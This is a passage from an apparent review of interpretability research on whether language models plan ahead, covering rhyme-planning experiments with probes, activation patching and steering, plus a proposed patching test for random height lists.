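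Another approach is to put a random string in the prompt and tell the model to base its choices on it. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) included this approach among its comparisons. In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a prompt of this kind against a method in which the model lists options for one decision, such as the setting of a story, and an external random-number generator picks one. The model then lists options for the next decision given that pick, and it writes the answer only after all the picks are in the text.

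With Claude Opus 4.8, the dice method made open-ended chat answers 7.1 times as varied as ordinary sampling, counting only answers of similar quality. It reached the same variety as the random-string prompt with about 1/38 as many answers. The gains remained under greedy decoding because the dice rolls had already determined the random choices and the model only had to follow them.

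## Changing the hidden state to see whether the plan matters

Because a probe can find information that the model never uses, researchers also change the hidden state and see whether the later text changes. They have mostly done this with rhyming couplets, where the first line sets the sound that the second line must end on. The same method could work on lists of numbers.

The couplet experiments started with a 2025 study by Anthropic of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model followed "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) summarizes the main evidence. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" (patterns of activity that each stand for one concept) were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line became "His hunger was a powerful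 habit", so the words before the rhyme changed as well. In a sample of 25 poems, injecting a feature for another word made the line end in that word 70% of the time. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

Claude 3.5 Haiku and the tool that extracted its features are private, so later studies used open models. Several of these studies also used two simpler methods, activation patching and steering.

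### Patching and steering one couplet

Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. Nicole Ma and Nick Rui used it in *Where's the Plan?*, and one of their examples works like this:

1. Ask the model to finish a couplet whose first line is "She felt a sudden sense of fright". It might end the second line with "night".
2. Run the same prompt with "fear" in place of "fright", and save the hidden state at one token and layer.
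3. Run the "fright" prompt again. When the model reaches that token and layer, overwrite its hidden state with the saved one.
4. Let the model finish the second line, and check whether it rhymes with "fear".

After one such patch at the last word of the first line, the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear". The prompt still contained "fright", so the new rhyme probably came from the patch. Repeating this over many samples, tokens and layers shows where a patch can change the rhyme.

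Steering adds a direction to the hidden state instead of replacing it. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, used 85 first lines for each of ten rhyme sounds. For the couplet above, the calculation would be

v = average state for lines that rhyme with "fear" − average state for lines that rhyme with "fright",

new state = old state + m × v.

The number m sets the strength of the push, and Maar and colleagues used 1.5. Averaging removes most of what is specific to any one line. A patch instead carries over every difference between two runs, which is why Ma and Rui's paired prompts differ by a single word.

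Strong steering can also push a hidden state outside its normal range. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) tested a published feature that makes Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, decline to answer questions about unfamiliar names. Strong steering had a large effect, but setting the feature to values that occur naturally barely changed the answers. Steering a feature can therefore produce a behavior even when the model hardly relies on that feature for it.

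### Information that the model doesn't use

Ma and Rui's probes did much better on couplets than on ordinary text, where their predictions eight tokens ahead were no better than predictions based on word frequencies. In the couplets, the rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break on average, yet probes at the line break often identified it or its sound. In the largest model of each family, these probes were clearly more accurate than probes at the first word of the second line. In the Gemma-3 family, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest.

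The patching results varied much more. The table shows how often the second line switched to the other rhyme when Ma and Rui patched every layer at one token. Each figure comes from 100 lines.

| Model | Patch at the last word of line 1 | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
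| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma-3-27B clearly used the information at the line break. Patching its most effective layer there redirected 63% of the rhymes, with a 95% interval of 48% to 78%. The interval is wide because the experiment had only five pairs of prompts, and the rate for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. Patches at the last word worked in the early layers and lost most of their effect around layer 30, just as patches at the line break began to work. Most of the effect ran through five attention heads, the components that copy information between tokens.

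Ma and Rui also tested whether any disruption to the hidden state would produce the target rhyme. At the last word, they inserted either a state of all zeros or one from an unrelated sentence about the weather. Neither produced the rhyme at a rate much above zero, so the content of the inserted state mattered.

In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, a probe can read the coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break, but changing that state has almost no effect. This is likely because the line break picks up the sound of the last word, while later tokens get the sound directly from the word itself.

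A patch can fail to change the output even when the model uses the patched information. When researchers patch only the line break, the state at "fright" remains intact, and a model that reads both places might keep the original rhyme. Che and Li point out that removing one copy of information can leave behavior unchanged if other copies remain. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) makes the broader point that a failed test shows only that one method didn't find the information in one place, and the model may still have it.

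Even in Gemma-3-27B, where the patch succeeded, it transferred only a rhyme sound. This doesn't show that the model had committed to a specific word, since "appear", "near" and "year" would all fit.

### When a patch changes only the next word

Jacopin's experiments show that an intervention can easily change the text without changing a plan. In one test, Gemma 2 2B received pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line. Jacopin copied the whole hidden state at the line break from one poem to the other, at every layer, and let the model write the fourth line. The model switched to the other rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying, a difference that could be due to chance. The two hidden states were measurably different, so the state at the line break did contain information about how the third line ended.

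Another test steered the same model toward a particular word at the line break. The word opened the fourth line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end of the line did not change. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which starts with the injected word but keeps the poem's original rhyme.

Jacopin also found that some lines counted as redirected only because they contained the injected word. When those lines were excluded, steering did not make the new rhyme more common. The same problem would arise with numbers, because changing the hidden state at a comma can easily alter the next number, and the later numbers may simply follow from that one.

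### Why the studies disagree about how much models plan

Maar and colleagues conclude that all 23 models they tested, ranging from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, plan ahead. Most of their measurements agree with Ma and Rui's, although the two studies' conclusions seem to conflict. In both studies, intervening at the last word changed the rhyme in most models. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, and Ma and Rui didn't test the Gemma 2 family.

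The disagreement is mainly about what the last-word effect means. Maar and colleagues count it as forward planning, because an early change has a predictable effect on a later word. Ma and Rui describe the same models as referring back to the rhyme word while they write. Steering at "fright" may make the model act as if the line had ended in "fear". That would change the rhyme even if the model did not consider the later word until it had to write it.

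Maar and colleagues have further evidence that models prepare for the rhyme. They took second lines that models had written, removed the first line and the final word, and asked the models to fill it in. If the models had written toward a rhyme, they should produce it again even without the first line. They did so more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme at similar rates. In one example, steering Gemma2 9B toward the "-ight" sound changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

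This is good evidence that the words before a rhyme help set it up, but the preparation may begin late in the line. In Gemma2 9B, the two attention heads that carried the rhyme usually affected the next word only toward the end of the line.

Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning requires such preparation, and they found less of it in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for a new one. The larger models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%, so the features affected the ending.

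To test whether the steered lines had prepared for the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original and the steered lines, then steered the model toward that rhyme as it completed each one. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the steered lines had not prepared for it any better. Both groups tested Qwen3 models, so a difference in models can't fully explain their different conclusions. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and stopped steering before the final test, whereas Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued steering. Steering during the test would make a small advantage from the preceding words harder to detect.

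Hanna and Ameisen found clearer evidence of planning in the choice between "a" and "an". Their smallest models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model was right on more than 80% of the examples that needed "an". Removing features for words such as "accountant" made correct uses of "an" less likely. Making those features five times as strong helped when a model had failed, including in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models.

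Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, found a similar mechanism in models with only 1 to 3 billion parameters. These models predicted the upcoming word and used its sound to choose the article. In one test, they translated a Chinese sentence that contained an invented word. Changing only the part of the word's representation that encodes its initial sound shifted the models' preference from "a" to "an". But this prompt supplied the noun, while Hanna and Ameisen's models had to infer it from a description. The model size needed for planning therefore depends on the task.

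*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* applies a stricter test for whether a model planned a specific word. Suppressing the feature for that word must change the tokens that lead up to it and also remove the word from the output. Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but no feature met these criteria. Features for "habit" had an effect only immediately before the model wrote the word, so the researchers concluded that the model was improvising. This is compatible with the steering results, because a model can carry a rhyme's sound forward without having picked the word.

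The same model did meet the criteria in some programming tasks. The researchers classified 13 of 60 tasks as planning and 11 as improvisation. One planned token was the 2 in the formula n(n+1)(n+2)/6. When the researchers suppressed the features for that 2 before the model wrote the formula, the model tried a different method, which failed. However, unlike any particular number in a random list, that 2 is mathematically required.

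The researchers also do not classify a case if the later token already appears in the prompt, since the model may simply be looking back at it. Height lists often have this problem because heights can repeat.

### A patching test for random numbers

The design below is a proposal. There appears to be no published patching study of random-number lists, and Yan and colleagues' height experiment did not alter any hidden states. As a precedent for the basic step, *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) describes copying a state between two runs of the same prompt while the model is writing.

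The test needs pairs of lists with the same height at one place and the same two heights after it, but a different third height. For example:

| List | Current height | Next two heights | Target height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | 175 | 168, 181 | 190 |
| Recipient | 175 | 168, 181 | 164 |

The researcher then does the following:

1. Save the donor's hidden states at the comma after 175, at every layer.
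2. Run the recipient list to the same comma and overwrite its states there.
3. Insert "168, 181," into the text, whatever the patched model would have written.
4. Read the probabilities for the target height and calculate its expected value.
5. Do the same without a patch for both lists.

The result can use the same kind of scale as Che and Li's tests:

transfer = (patched value − recipient value) / (donor value − recipient value).

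If the expected target is 166 cm in the recipient, 186 cm in the donor and 171 cm after the patch, the transfer is 5/20, or 0.25. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it reproduced the donor's value. To combine many pairs, the researcher should use the list with the higher target as the donor in each pair, then average the numerators and denominators separately before dividing. Otherwise a pair with nearly equal targets could dominate the result.

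Expected values also show changes that greedy decoding would miss. For example, a patch could double the probability of 190 while leaving 164 as the most likely height.

Step 3 matters because a patch could otherwise affect the target through the written numbers. The program in the earlier example keeps 80% of the last height's distance from the average. If a patch raised the next height by 10 cm, the one after it would rise by 8 cm and the target by 6.4 cm, even without a plan. With the two heights fixed, the patch can affect the target only if later tokens use the changed state at the comma.

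The current height must also match, because the comma's state probably contains information about the number just before it, much as the line break's state contains the sound of the previous word. Suppose a program writes the average of the last three heights and reads the current one from the comma. If a patch made it read 165 as 195, the target would rise by 10 cm, again without any planning.

If too few natural matches exist, a researcher can insert the same two heights into both lists. The donor's comparison run must then contain those heights too. This test is weaker because numbers the model wouldn't have written might make it abandon a plan.

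Even a well-matched patch can carry over other information, such as the recent average or which heights the list has already used. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes this among the main risks of patching, along with creating states that never occur naturally. One safeguard is to choose donors whose target differs from a text-only baseline's prediction. If the donor's earlier numbers suggest 170 but its target is 190, a patched value that moves toward 190 is harder to explain by a simple summary of those numbers.

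Several checks can catch mistakes in the code or design:

- Replacing a state with itself should change nothing, as Jacopin confirmed for couplets.
- Patching only the output of the last layer should not affect the target, because later tokens never read it.
- Replacing the states at every token of the list so far should reproduce the donor's target almost exactly.
- A donor with a different history but the same target as the recipient should have little effect on the target.

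The possible results would have different implications:

| What happens to the target height | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| It moves only when the current heights differ | The patch carried over the current number |
| It moves toward the value that the donor's earlier numbers predict | The patch carried a summary of the list |
| It moves about as much with unrelated donors | The patch disrupted the model |
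| It moves toward the donor's target even when the baseline predicts otherwise | The state contained information about the later number, and the model could use it |
| It doesn't move, although the checks work | The model doesn't depend on this comma alone |

A shift toward the donor's target would be evidence of forward planning. The shift should raise the probability of 190 in particular to count as a commitment to 190. If 188, 189 and 191 also become more likely, the state may contain only a tendency toward tall people.

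A further test would show whether the model normally relies on the state at the comma. The researcher could replace that state with the average state at the same place across many lists, keep the next two heights fixed, and see whether the target is still linked to its own list. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in the height task, Che and Li found a direction that had a strong effect when they inserted it but a weak one when they removed it, so a successful patch alone wouldn't show that the model normally relies on the state.

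If the patch has no effect, the plan might still exist at earlier commas or across several tokens. Patching longer and longer stretches of the list would test this, although longer patches also carry over more of the donor's history. Ma and Rui's experience with five prompt pairs suggests using many more and calculating uncertainty across pairs, since repeated samples from one pair are not independent evidence.

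Yan and colleagues' account predicts that the transfer will be low at the start of a list, when the model is still changing its plan, and higher later. The comparison should use only heights written before any repeating cycle begins. Otherwise the patch might carry over the donor's place in the cycle, which would also move the target toward the donor's next number.
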